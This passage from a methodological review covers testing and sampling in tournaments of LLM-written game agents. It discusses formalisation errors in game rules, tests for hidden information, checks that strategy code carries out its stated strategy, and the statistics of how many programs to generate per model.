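Models can also make the opposite mistake and follow rules that aren't there. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a trading game whose human-written formal rules lacked two rules that common sense would require, though the game was playable without them. When Gemini models had to predict the next position, they assumed the missing rules applied without saying so. But Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omissions when the researchers asked it directly whether the rules contained mistakes. Asking this question before generating any code takes very little effort.

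### Hidden information and the Beacon game

A test of moves compares complete positions, including the parts that players can't see. It contains no record of what each player knows, so it can't detect errors in the functions that handle hidden information. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. A model with no information about the hidden square wrote a simulator that scored perfectly on moves but was right about what a player sees in only 2% of cases.

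These functions therefore need their own tests. Lehrach and colleagues used the history test that Serapio and colleagues later adopted, and had the simulator replay each proposed history to check that it matched what the player had seen. The test is weaker when the records contain only one player's view, since the code may then produce a history that matches that view for the wrong reasons. With such records, the code for Bargaining passed every check on the games it was generated from but only 67% of the checks on new games.

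Even a dedicated test can fail if random games end too soon. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show this. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must make eight moves. On every move, the player's type determines which of two actions is safe and which loses immediately. A safe move therefore reveals the type to an opponent who knows the rules. Players who survive then guess each other's type, and the better guess wins. Competent players always reach the guessing stage and draw, because both guess correctly. Two random players reach it once in 65,536 games on average.

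Aguilar Martín then gave one competent player a faulty inference function, which works correctly until the last round and then returns the wrong type. In 2,000 random games, 8,156 checks found no fault, but the player lost all 1,200 of its matches. When one of the random games was replaced with a game played by a competent planner using the true rules, the checks found four mismatches and the function failed the test.

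Beacon was designed as an extreme case, and random testing works well for some real games. Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, has only 12 situations that a player can tell apart, and 80 random games have at least a 99.7% chance of covering all of them. Leduc poker is larger, but its longest betting sequences come from reckless raising, so random players reach them more often than good players do.

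One competently played game would not be enough to test the 5×5 game either. If 27.5% of such games reach the move limit, there is a 96% chance that at least one of ten will. But evenly matched planners tend to reach the limit with equal numbers of pieces, in which case the tiebreak has no effect. A test should therefore include games between players of different strength. Lehrach and colleagues included some in their 10,000-move test by choosing a random player or a planner separately for each side.

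### When the generated rules are the referee

In all of these experiments, the researchers had a correct version of the game. They used it to produce the right answers for the acceptance test and to referee the matches, so a planner with a faulty simulator lost and the fault became visible. A tournament on a newly formalised game usually has no such referee, so the generated rules determine which moves are legal, when a match ends and who has won.

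Suppose two generated agents play 100 matches of the 5×5 game. Agent A collects pieces and avoids risks, while agent B goes straight for the general. B captures the general in 30 matches and A in 10, and the other 60 reach the move limit with A ahead on pieces. Under the true rules, the player with more pieces wins at the move limit, so A wins 70 to 30. If the rule code lacks this tiebreak, those 60 matches are draws, and B wins 60 to 40 with each draw counted as half a point. The moves are the same in both cases, and nothing in the match records looks wrong.

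The fault also affects every agent equally, so no agent does suspiciously badly because of it. If both of Aguilar Martín's planners had used the faulty simulator, under a referee with the same fault, each would have won about half the time. Running more matches would only give a more precise ranking for the wrong game. Some errors do show up during play. If the code forbids a legal move, for instance, it will reject that move from agents that follow the description, whereas a missing tiebreak causes no such conflict.

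Models from early 2025 often made errors in the code that ends a game and names the winner. In *Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote 108 programs for 12 board games, and the researchers tested the programs by playing them by hand. Of all the programs, 39% had no errors. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 56% of its programs without errors. In 29 of the 108 programs, the game ended at the wrong time or the code named the wrong winner.

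Such errors tend to move a ranking less when it covers more games. In *GENSTRAT*, 34 of the 50 rulebooks omitted or misstated a detail of what the code did. The researchers replayed in full the two games with a bug in the code and two others where the wording seemed most likely to matter, and no model moved by more than one place. But that ranking averaged results over 50 games, and a tournament with only one game has no others to dilute the error.

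### Tests that work without a correct version

Some tests need no reference. Serapio and colleagues check whether the code has the required functions, and then whether random play obeys rules that hold for any game. For example, the same move from the same position must always have the same result, and an unfinished game must have at least one legal move. GPT-4o's code passed 98.4% of the checks for required functions and 84.6% of the checks for general rules. But it passed only 33.8% of the checks against model-written playthroughs of the particular game, and 14.0% of those on hidden information. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones should do better. But even for newer models, passing the general checks is little evidence that the code follows a particular game's rules, since a simulator without the tiebreak would pass them all.

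Rare rules are easier to test by setting up a suitable position than by waiting for play to reach one. *GameGen-Verifier* (2026) places the game directly in a chosen state and checks what happens next. For the tiebreak, this could be a position at move 99 in which one side has an extra piece and no capture is possible. One such test replaces more than a hundred random games, provided that whoever writes it knows about the rule.

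*GameSmith* (2026), in which a model invents new two-player games, adds tests whose results the researchers know in advance. Every outcome must stay the same if they change only how the code represents moves, and at least one must change if they change a rule. The second test also helps check the sample of test games, because if deleting the tiebreak changes nothing, those games never used it. *GameSmith* also alters the hidden part of a position and checks that no hidden information leaks to the player. The generated code has less room for error than in the other projects because the model writes only the code for legal moves, the next state and the winner, while a fixed template handles observations and rewards.

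When recorded play from a real game is available, *Mind-Studio* (2026) selects the moments when something other than routine movement happens and gives them to the model that writes the simulator. It then uses held-out replays to choose between versions of the simulator. Selecting test cases in the same way as those moments would make a small sample more informative, but it can't add events that never occur in the recordings.

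### A procedure for larger games

1. **Complete the description before generating code.** The researcher lists every way the game can end, who wins in each case and what each player can see at each stage. A model then looks for missing or ambiguous rules, and a person decides what the text should say.

2. **Obtain a second implementation, and compare everything if possible.** As with smaller games, a model from another family should write it independently. If the game has only thousands of reachable positions, as tic-tac-toe does, a program can compare the two versions in all of them.

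3. **Test each rule from a position just before it applies.** A person works out the correct result from the text, which guards against a mistake that both implementations share. Deleting the rule from the code should then make at least one test fail.

4. **Compare the implementations on new games.** About 300 random games give a 95% chance of finding a disagreement that affects 1% of them. The researcher adds games by competent players, some evenly matched and some not, and compares what each player sees as well as the moves and payoffs.

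5. **Replay a pilot tournament.** The researcher records every move and chance event and runs them through the second implementation before looking at the ranking. This tests the positions that the agents actually reach, so it doesn't depend on random play getting there. In *GENSTRAT*, the independently rebuilt games reproduced all 80 of the recorded matches that the researchers replayed.

6. **Trace every disagreement back to the text.** If the tournament's rule code was wrong, the researcher corrects it and runs all the matches again. If the description was wrong too, the agents also need replacing, because their generator wrote them for a different game.

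## Checking that each agent's code carries out its strategy

Correct rules don't guarantee a meaningful ranking, because a generated agent's code can differ from the strategy it is supposed to follow. A program can crash, take too long to move or choose an illegal move. It can also run without errors but play a different strategy from the one described.

Silent misplay, in which a program plays a different strategy from the one intended, is the worst of the four faults for anyone interpreting the ranking. A crash produces an error message, a clock records a slow move, and the rule code rejects an illegal one. But silent misplay produces an ordinary match record and score, which the researcher then credits to the intended strategy. If a program meant to play tit-for-tat plays something else and wins, that program did beat its opponents, but the researcher would wrongly conclude that tit-for-tat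 beat them.

### A bug that lasted 38 years

Human programmers make this mistake too. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran programs from that tournament running again and found a bug in Champion, which is named after its author and originally finished second.

Champion cooperates for ten moves and plays tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected, has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and has a cooperation rate lower than a random number between 0 and 1. The code counts the opponent's cooperative moves but didn't reset the count at the start of a match, so the count could carry over from the previous one.

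Suppose Champion plays 151 rounds against a program that always cooperates, and then meets one that always defects. At move 26 of the second match, the opponent's cooperation rate should be close to zero, and Champion should almost always defect. If the code still includes the count of cooperative moves from the first match, it calculates a rate of about 580%, and Champion keeps cooperating until about move 250.

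According to a comment in the code, it was typed in 1979 and fixed in 2017. Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times with the fix, and Champion came 12th. They don't know whether the bug affected the published result, because Axelrod may have run each match separately, which would have started the count at zero each time. Chance or a lost change to the code could also explain the difference. But a separate Python version that they wrote from Axelrod's description also dropped further than any other leading entry.

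Language models introduce errors of their own when they turn words into code. In *LEAR* (Gurkan, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly rewrote the rules of simulated agents that collect food and other resources. In one version, the model changed a plain-English outline of the rules and then translated it into code. To check for food on the left, for example, it often invented a variable called `if-food-left` instead of reading the agent's list of observations. A verifier sent faulty code back for correction, but some still got through, and agents running it did nothing.

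The agents that began as outlines scored worst, and Gurkan and colleagues mainly blame the translation into code. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that outlines lead to worse strategies. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* also found bugs in LLM-written agents.

### GAMA's test of strategy code

Mensfelt and colleagues tested strategies separately from rules. Their prompt contained tit-for-tat in Prolog as a worked example, and the model had to code five other strategies from descriptions of one or two sentences:

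- **Default move:** always play the default move, which is to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Anti-default move:** always play the opposite of the default move.
- **Anti-tit-for-tat:** start with the default move, then play the opposite of the opponent's last move.
- **Best response:** start with the default move, then play whatever earns the most against the opponent's last move.
- **Random:** choose each move with equal probability.

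Each program played four rounds against anti-tit-for-tat and passed if its total payoff matched a target. GPT-4o's programs were all correct for all five strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were all correct except for one of the five best-response programs and one of the five random programs. One of these two crashed, and the other failed the semantic check. Mensfelt and colleagues point out that best response and random differ most from the tit-for-tat example.

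The results are encouraging, but the descriptions were much shorter and more precise than the strategies that models invent. The sample was also small, so even 25 correct programs out of 25 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

### Why a total can match when the strategy is wrong

It is hard to tell from a total payoff which moves produced it. The table shows four rounds against anti-tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where C means cooperate and D means defect. The totals come from working through each strategy by hand, not from the GAMA paper. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

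| Program under test | Its moves | Opponent's moves | Its payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C | C D D D | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | C D C D | C D C D | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 8 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D D | C D D C | 3, 0, 1, 5 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D | C D D C | 3, 0, 1, 5 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defecting first | D C C D | C C D D | 5, 3, 0, 1 | 9 |
| Best response | C D D D | C D C C | 3, 1, 5, 5 | 14 |
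| Cooperate once, then always defect | C D D D | C D C C | 3, 1, 5, 5 | 14 |
| Always defect | D D D D | C C C C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

The test can tell GAMA's four non-random strategies apart, since their totals are 3, 8, 14 and 20. But a faulty program may play a strategy that isn't on the list. If tit-for-tat had been among the strategies to code, a program that played grim trigger would have passed, because the two make different moves only in round five, when tit-for-tat cooperates again. A version of tit-for-tat that wrongly defects first would also have passed, but comparing the moves would catch that error in the first round.

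There are 16 possible sequences of four moves, but they produce only ten different totals. Three of the 16 give 14, the total expected of best response, so a program that chose every move at random would pass as best response about 19% of the time. The random strategy has no single correct total, so comparing its total with a fixed target can't confirm that the code carries it out.

Defecting always earns more in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a correct best-response program defects in every round after its opening move. A program that does the same without reading the payoffs can't be distinguished from it in this game, whatever the opponent or number of rounds.

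Changing the payoffs can distinguish a correct best-response program from one that ignores payoffs. In Stag Hunt, the best reply to cooperation is cooperation and the best reply to defection is defection, so a correct best-response program plays tit-for-tat. In Hawk-Dove, both replies are reversed, so it plays anti-tit-for-tat. The program that ignores payoffs still defects from the second round on in both games.

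This difference matters when a tournament covers several games. In Mensfelt and colleagues' tournament, best response earned the highest average payoff across the five games. If its code had not used the payoffs, the result reported for best response would still have been correct in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Stag Hunt it would have come from a different strategy.

The GAMA paper gives the test's length as four rounds in its text but ten in its list of settings. Ten rounds would distinguish tit-for-tat (21 points) from the version that defects first (26) and from grim trigger (39), but not best response from its imitation, because both would score 44.

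### How ProxyWar tests and repairs its agents

*ProxyWar*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, tests much more thoroughly whether agents run. Eighteen models wrote Python agents for nine games, including Sudoku, Connect Four and poker. Each model wrote five agents per game, or 45 in all. An agent receives what it is allowed to see of the game and a list of legal moves, and returns one move.

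The tests come in four layers. The first checks that the code parses and contains the required class and method. The second checks that the agent returns legal moves in the right format. The third has the agent play several moves in a row and puts it in special situations, such as having to bet all its chips in poker. The fourth checks how the agent handles unusual inputs, including finished games and positions with no legal move, and measures how long it takes to respond. If an agent fails, the model receives the error messages and can revise the code up to three times.

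During the tournament, each agent runs in a separate process with limited memory and restricted access to files and the network, so a program that crashes or gets stuck can't crash or stall its opponent, and no program can call a model. An agent that spends more than 45 seconds on a decision is eliminated from that round. Crashes and illegal moves also carry penalties.

Between 75.6% and 100% of each model's agents reached the tournament, and for six of the 18 models, all 45 did. Errors during play were rare, with rates ranging from 0.07% for the most reliable models to 3.4% for Phi-4. Reporting such errors per match as well as per move is helpful, because a failure rate of 0.1% per move would affect about 6% of matches that last 60 moves.

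None of the four layers compares the code with a strategy. The models in *ProxyWar* choose a strategy while writing the program, so there is no separate description to compare the code with. An agent meant to block its opponent in Connect Four can check the wrong column and still pass every layer, because its moves are legal. *ProxyWar* doesn't need to detect this error, since it measures how well models write working programs. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about strategies should ask each model to describe its strategy before writing the code.

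Comments in the code can partly replace a description. Gurkan and colleagues found that the comments in their highest-scoring agents matched what the code did. They did not check the other agents, where mismatches are probably more common.

### What repairing and discarding do to the sample

Repair can matter as much as the quality of the first draft. These figures are from *ProxyWar*:

| Model | Tests passed by first draft | Bugs repaired | Agents that reached play | Matches won |
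|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 38.8% |
| Mercury-Coder | 89.0% | 0% | 77.8% | 18.7% |
| Magistral Small | 81.1% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 19.7% |

Magistral Small wrote the worst first drafts of all 18 models but repaired nearly all of its bugs, so almost all of its agents played. Mercury-Coder started from better code, but more than a fifth of its agents did not play. If the models had been allowed no repairs, or ten attempts instead of three, different agents would have entered the tournament. Every model therefore needs the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

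A repair can also change the strategy. The easiest way to stop a program from crashing is often to catch the error and return a fixed move:

```python
try:
    return planned_move(their_moves)
except Exception:
    return "clean"
```

Suppose `planned_move` works until the opponent first attacks, then crashes every week after that. Without the repair, the first attack would reveal the fault, but the repair hides it by playing a legal fallback move after each crash. The agent then shows no errors however often the opponent attacks, and it passes any test that checks only whether its moves are legal. Researchers should therefore repeat the strategy tests after every repair and record how often an agent uses a fallback.

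Discarding failed programs also shifts the sample toward simple strategies, because complicated ones are harder to code. Suppose a model writes 50 simple strategies and 50 complicated ones, and all the simple programs pass but only half of the complicated ones do. Complicated strategies would then make up half of what the model proposed but only a third of the tournament. Anyone who used the entrants to study the model's preferences would overestimate its preference for simple strategies.

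The 2025 study by Willis and colleagues may have lost complicated strategies, because it replaced any strategy whose code the researchers couldn't fix. Their 2026 study instead translated the same prose into code again. This is better for studying what models propose, since a strategy stays in the sample as long as one attempt succeeds. With either method, researchers should publish the number of attempts and discarded programs for each model and each type of strategy.

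Any repair should make the code match the description without changing the plan, even if the plan is foolish, because improving it would hide what the model did.

### When a crash counts as a loss

Many tournaments treat a failure as a defeat. In CodeClash, a model wins the round if its opponent submits invalid code. This simple rule gives models a reason to test their work, though many don't. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review the models' work and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. Yet o3 ranked third of the eight models, so a model that rarely tests its code can do well.

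Counting a crash as a loss combines reliability and strategy in one number. Suppose agent A crashes in 20 of its 100 matches against agent B and wins 60% of the matches it completes. A then wins 48 of the 80 completed matches, and B wins 32. Adding A's 20 crashes to B's wins makes the final score 52 to 48 for B. A has the better strategy against B, and B is the more reliable program, but the score shows only that B won.

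Illegal moves can have an even larger effect. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition where the models played live. They had Flash write a program that checks each proposed move and requests another if it is illegal. In 16 one-player games, this raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, above the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.707. In 16 two-player games, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against Pro and lost 38.2%.

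These results show that legality alone can decide which model ranks higher. Because Pro played without a checker, they aren't evidence that Flash is the better strategist. Comparing the models' strategies would require giving both the checker.

Slow code can have a similar effect even when it doesn't fail. In *ProxyWar*'s Sudoku contest, GPT-4.1's agent used more advanced search methods than DeepSeek-R1's, but GPT-4.1's agent ran almost 28 times slower and did worse.

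Leaving out crashed matches can also bias the ranking. If a poker agent crashes whenever it has to bet all its chips, removing those matches removes its hardest decisions. Researchers should therefore publish two rankings, one that counts crashes as losses and one that includes only completed matches, and list the number and causes of each agent's failures. If the order is the same in both, crashes are unlikely to explain it. If it differs, researchers can fix the fault, check that the strategy hasn't changed, and replay the affected matches.

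Which version matters more depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model to write working agents should care about crashes and about agents that never passed the tests. Claims about strategy should rest mainly on completed matches.

Sometimes a rough calculation can rule out failed agents as the explanation for a low win rate. In *ProxyWar*, 24.4% of Qwen2.5-Coder's agents never got to play. Even if its 13.4% win rate counted each of those agents as losing every match, the agents that did play would have won only about 18% of theirs, still far below DeepSeek-R1's 39.6%.

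### A test set for strategies

To build a good test set, a person, or a model that hasn't seen the code, first works out the expected moves from the written strategy.

The program then plays opponents whose moves the researcher has fixed in advance. The Python library named after Axelrod does this for its own strategies. As the Axelrod library's *Writing tests for the new strategy* explains, each test lists the moves that both players should make, round by round. For the campaign example, a test of this kind could look like this:

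```python
C, D = "clean", "attack"

def moves_against(program, script):
    mine = []
    for week in range(len(script)):
        mine.append(program(mine, script[:week]))
    return mine

script   = [C, D, C, C, D, D, C]
expected = [C, C, D, C, C, D, D]
assert moves_against(next_move, script) == expected
```

This script contains a single attack, a return to clean campaigning and then two attacks in a row. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in week four, when tit-for-tat stops retaliating for the first attack and grim trigger continues. A program that retaliates only after two attacks in a row and the faulty version that copies its own last move both differ from tit-for-tat in week three.

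If matches are short and a program never chooses at random, a researcher can test its move after every history it can reach. Over ten rounds there are only 1,023 such histories, one for each possible sequence of earlier moves by the opponent, and scripts covering all 512 sequences of nine opposing moves reach every one. A second program, written independently from the same description, can supply the expected moves, which are too many to write out by hand. A person then needs to check only the cases where the two programs disagree.

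Other faults appear only in longer or repeated matches. Champion changes its behaviour at move 26, so a ten-round test would never reach its last rule. Each threshold in a description, such as a round number or a cooperation rate, needs one test just before it and one just after. The same copy of the program should also play two matches in a row, and its moves in the second should be the same as a fresh copy's. This test would have exposed Champion's bug if the first opponent had cooperated and the second had defected.

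Programs that choose at random need a different kind of test. The Axelrod library fixes the random seed so that the program makes the same choices every time. But marcharper (2020), a contributor to the library, describes having to search for a new seed that reproduces the expected moves when an old one no longer works. Such a test shows that the program can make those moves, but doesn't show whether it makes them with the right probability. The researcher can check the probability by having the program make a thousand moves. A program that cooperates with probability one half will cooperate between 459 and 541 times in about 99% of such tests. It should cooperate about as often after the opponent cooperates as after the opponent defects, unless the strategy requires a difference.

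If a strategy's description mentions payoffs, its program should also be run with the payoffs of Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove. A strategy that depends only on past moves should play the same way under all three sets of payoffs, and best response should change as described above.

*How to write tests*, from Nashpy, another Python library for game theory, recommends checking that each new test can fail. For tit-for-tat, the researcher can replace `their_moves` with `my_moves` in the last line and run the test again. If the faulty program passes, the opponent's script doesn't expose the error.

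Finally, someone should read the code, starting with the lines that never ran during the tests, which software can list. They should look for fallback moves, values that carry over from one match to the next, and conditions that depend on the length of the match. Reading every program is practical for a few dozen short ones. For thousands, the researcher can run the automatic tests on all of them and read a random sample, along with every program that finishes near the top. Willis and colleagues also checked whether programs behaved in line with their assigned attitudes, but this check can miss errors, because a cooperative program can cooperate often and still have the wrong rule for retaliation.

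A test can fail because the strategy's description is ambiguous, even if the code is correct. For example, if the strategy is to retaliate when the opponent attacks "too often", the limit might be 30% of weeks in one program and 50% in another, and both would fit the description. As with ambiguous rules, the researcher should choose one reading before the tournament, or enter both versions and see whether the choice affects their rank.

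## How many agents to generate from each model and prompt

A model given the same prompt again usually writes a different program, which may play much better or much worse. A claim that one model writes stronger programs than another therefore rests on a sample, even when every program passes its tests. A thousand games between one program from each model show very precisely which program is better, but not which model would usually write the better one. Significance tests don't solve this problem, because a small p-value can correctly describe a difference between two observed runs without showing that the methods behind them differ (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

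### An auction tournament with two programs per prompt

The delivery-auction tournament in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* can be used to measure this variation because Danassis and Goel generated two programs from every combination of model and prompting method. In each match, two programs each run a delivery company with two vehicles and bid against each other for 50 delivery jobs, one job at a time. The lower bidder wins the job and is paid its bid. After the auction, each company plans its vehicles' routes, and the company with the higher profit wins the match. Bidding below cost can make sense for a job that lies on the way to likely later ones, so a good program has to plan ahead as well as estimate its opponent's costs.

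Each of four models wrote two programs with each of five prompting methods, for a total of 40. The models were GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's DeepThink R1. Three of the methods asked for a new program, using a prompt by one author, a prompt by the other author, or GPT-5's rewrite of the first author's prompt. The other two methods revised programs written from the first author's prompt. In one, the model saw how its program scored when playing against itself and could improve the code. In the other, GPT-5 listed improvements for the model to make.

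Their opponents included 17 programs that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Students on a 2020 graduate course at EPFL in Switzerland wrote 12 of them, and members of a laboratory there wrote the other five, which were simple baselines. In each tournament, every pair met twice, swapping companies for the second match, so each program played 112 matches. The 12 tournaments, played on four maps, had 38,304 matches in total.

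Five student programs led the ranking, and the best of them won an average of 108.2 matches per tournament. GPT-5's best program came sixth with 95.4 wins, 1.1 fewer than the fifth-placed student program, a difference about as large as chance would produce. The 33 LLM programs that lost to simple baselines all finished below a baseline that estimates an average delivery cost from ten made-up jobs and bids that amount every time.

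Danassis and Goel found few syntax errors in the LLM programs but many semantic bugs. Programs ignored the time limits, failed to deliver jobs they had won, or tried to load more than a vehicle could carry. Each model had to repair its own code from the error messages. Sometimes a model, usually one other than GPT-5, failed to fix a bug in 5 to 15 attempts, and the researchers started again with a new program. They had to generate "substantially more" than 40 programs to get 40 without known bugs, but don't give the number. The results therefore overstate what a user would get from a single request, probably by more for the other three models than for GPT-5.

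The students' code got no such help. When a student program crashed, the LLM program won the match. The student program that finished fourth crashed 5.75 times per tournament, and if it had won all of those matches it could have finished first. Unequal debugging therefore can't explain the students' lead. The choice of student programs might explain part of it. Eight of the 12 were the top eight in the course's own knockout tournament and the other four had done well against the baselines, while the LLM programs were selected only for running properly.

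The researchers also gave GPT-5 Pro the winning student's code and asked it for improvements. The new version won 89.7 matches and came tenth. This result comes from a single program, and another attempt might have done much better or worse, given how much the programs varied.

### Variation between programs and between tournaments

The same program usually won a similar number of matches from one tournament to the next. For most LLM programs, the standard deviation was between 2 and 7 wins, with a median of 2.8. Two programs from the same model and prompting method often differed far more. With GPT-5's list of improvements, GPT-5 wrote one program that won 25.0 matches and another that won 83.5. With the second author's prompt, its two programs won 94.6 and 59.3.

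The twins provide an estimate of the standard deviation between programs. If two twins differ by *d* wins, their estimated variance is *d*²/2. GPT-5's five pairs differ by 13.7, 35.3, 21.5, 58.5 and 3.4 wins, so the average variance is about 533 and the estimated standard deviation is 23.1. The table gives the same calculation for each model, based on the published results.

| Model | Average wins, ten programs | Standard deviation between twins | Weakest program | Strongest program |
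|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 75.5 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.2 | 15.5 | 7.3 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.1 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 67.9 |
| DeepThink R1 | 34.8 | 30.6 | 5.7 | 79.4 |

Averaging the variances of the four models gives a standard deviation of about 22 wins between twins. The corresponding figure for one program across tournaments is about 4, because a few erratic programs raise it above the median. Let σ be the first number, τ the second, *n* the number of independent programs per model and *T* the number of tournaments. The standard error of a model's average, meaning its typical error as an estimate of what the model would score over many more programs, is then

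√(σ²/*n* + τ²/(*nT*)).

Running more tournaments reduces only the second term, which is already tiny. With ten programs per model, the standard error is 7.0 wins after 12 tournaments and would still be 7.0 after 1,200. With 40 programs per model, it would fall to 3.5 after a single tournament. That tournament would have 177 programs and 31,152 matches if every pair met twice, which is fewer matches than in the original 12 tournaments combined. The main added work would be generating and debugging another 120 programs.

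The formula applies the law of total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same law to split the noise in ordinary benchmarks into a part from variation in the model's answers and a part from the choice of questions.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the most likely output every time, doesn't remove the variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and runs at temperature zero varied about as much as the others. Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, the researcher would just get the same program again and learn nothing about the other programs the model might write under slightly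 different conditions.

### What ten programs per model can establish

GPT-5's lead over Gemini is 34.3 wins, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 54, so GPT-5 was clearly the better generator under these prompting methods. Gemini's lead over Claude is only 4.1 wins, and the interval runs from 11 wins in Claude's favour to 19 in Gemini's. DeepThink's average is close to both, and its programs' results vary even more. The tournament therefore doesn't establish an order among Gemini, Claude and DeepThink. Danassis and Goel say they didn't set out to rank the models.

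A tournament with only one program per model would have been much less reliable. If someone picked one GPT-5 program and one Gemini program at random from the ten of each, Gemini's would have the higher average 11% of the time. Claude's would have a higher average than Gemini's 42% of the time, which is close to chance.

These intervals treat the ten programs as independent, but four of each model's ten are revisions of earlier ones. A revision can inherit a good route planner or a bad bidding rule from the original, so it provides less new information than a new program would. DeepThink's results suggest this happened. One of its original programs from the first author's prompt won 79.4 matches, and the two revisions with the same number in the results won 48.6 and 55.1. The other original won 13.3, and the two revisions with its number won 7.8 and 5.7. If the numbering shows which program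 each revision came from, these six programs provide little more information than two independent ones would. GPT-5's programs don't show the same pattern.

If programs come in families of *m* and the results within a family have correlation ρ, then *n* programs carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with families of three and a correlation of 0.5, six programs are about as informative as three independent ones.

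The correlation may depend on the model. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had seven models revise programs for 300 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301. Counting every revision as a new sample could therefore give 300 samples but only six different programs.

The simplest check is to leave out the revisions. The six fresh programs per model average 79.5 wins for GPT-5, 44.8 for Gemini, 40.0 for Claude and 38.5 for DeepThink. GPT-5 still leads Gemini by about 35 wins, with an interval of roughly 9 to 60, and Gemini, Claude and DeepThink remain close together. This check also excludes the programs that other models revised using GPT-5's advice, which weren't purely their own work.

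### Calculating the number of programs

A researcher should choose the number of programs according to the smallest difference that would matter. If two generators each supply *n* independent programs with standard deviation σ, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A test at the usual 5% level detects a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting Δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

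*n* ≈ 15.7(σ/Δ)².

With σ = 22 wins, the auction game would need these numbers of programs from each model:

| True difference in average wins out of 112 | Programs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 34 | 7 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 76 |
| 5 | 304 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many programs. The formula assumes that σ is known, so for very small samples it is safer to add one or two to the result. Gemini and Claude both varied less than average, but if their true difference is the observed 4.1 wins, detecting it reliably would still take about 210 programs from each. *ProxyWar* used five programs per model for each game. Here, that many would reliably detect only differences of about 39 wins or more, though *ProxyWar*'s overall ranking covers nine games.

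Generating hundreds of programs is realistic for short strategies (a 2026 study by Willis and colleagues included 9,216), but not for programs that need hours of manual debugging. Other work on generated code also suggests that two or three attempts are too few. *COMPASS* (2025) took 64 independent samples per model and problem to get stable averages.

The closest check on the calculation is *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), which tested LLM-based coding tools on improving a program that predicts flight delays. It ran six combinations of tool and model 52 times each, and scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations. Comparisons based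 on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between tools would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

Flight prediction isn't a game, so these numbers don't carry over directly to a tournament. The spread depends on the game, the model and the prompt, so a researcher should measure it in a pilot. A pilot gives only a rough estimate. With ten programs and roughly normal results, the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one, so it is sensible to plan for a larger spread than the pilot shows. It is also sensible to set the final number of programs before looking at which model is ahead, because otherwise a researcher may be tempted to stop when the preferred model happens to be winning.

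Repeated tournaments can also provide new programs if the models start from scratch each time. Yang and colleagues did this in ten tournaments for each pair of models in each game. The ten programs that GPT-5 wrote for a snake game had an average similarity of 0.41 after the first round and 0.16 by round 15, on a scale where 1 means identical text. Low similarity doesn't prove that the strategies differ, because programs with different text can still play the same way.

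### Prompt wording as a source of error

The standard deviation between twins measures only the variation from repeated use of the same prompt. Changing the prompt can also change the programs, and may help one model more than another. In the auction tournament, programs from the first author's prompt won 59.4 matches on average, and those from the second author's won 42.8. The first prompt did better with all four models, but GPT-5's lead over Gemini was 13 wins with the first prompt and 40 with the second.

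With two programs per model and prompt, chance could account for that change. Chance is a less likely explanation for Gemini's drop in wins after GPT-5's criticism. Gemini's two programs from the first author's prompt won 64.0 and 68.5 matches, while the two that followed GPT-5's suggestions won 9.5 and 7.3. A researcher who had tried only this method would have concluded that Gemini couldn't play the game.

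In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation among repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance, so some apparent effects of a prompt or model may be sampling noise. Relying on a single sample was also riskier for some models than others, as Gemini 3 Pro's rank hardly changed from sample to sample but Grok 4.1's changed a lot. The proportions of variance may differ for code. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for measuring how sensitive generated code is to changes in the prompt, which can be applied to any model and programming task.

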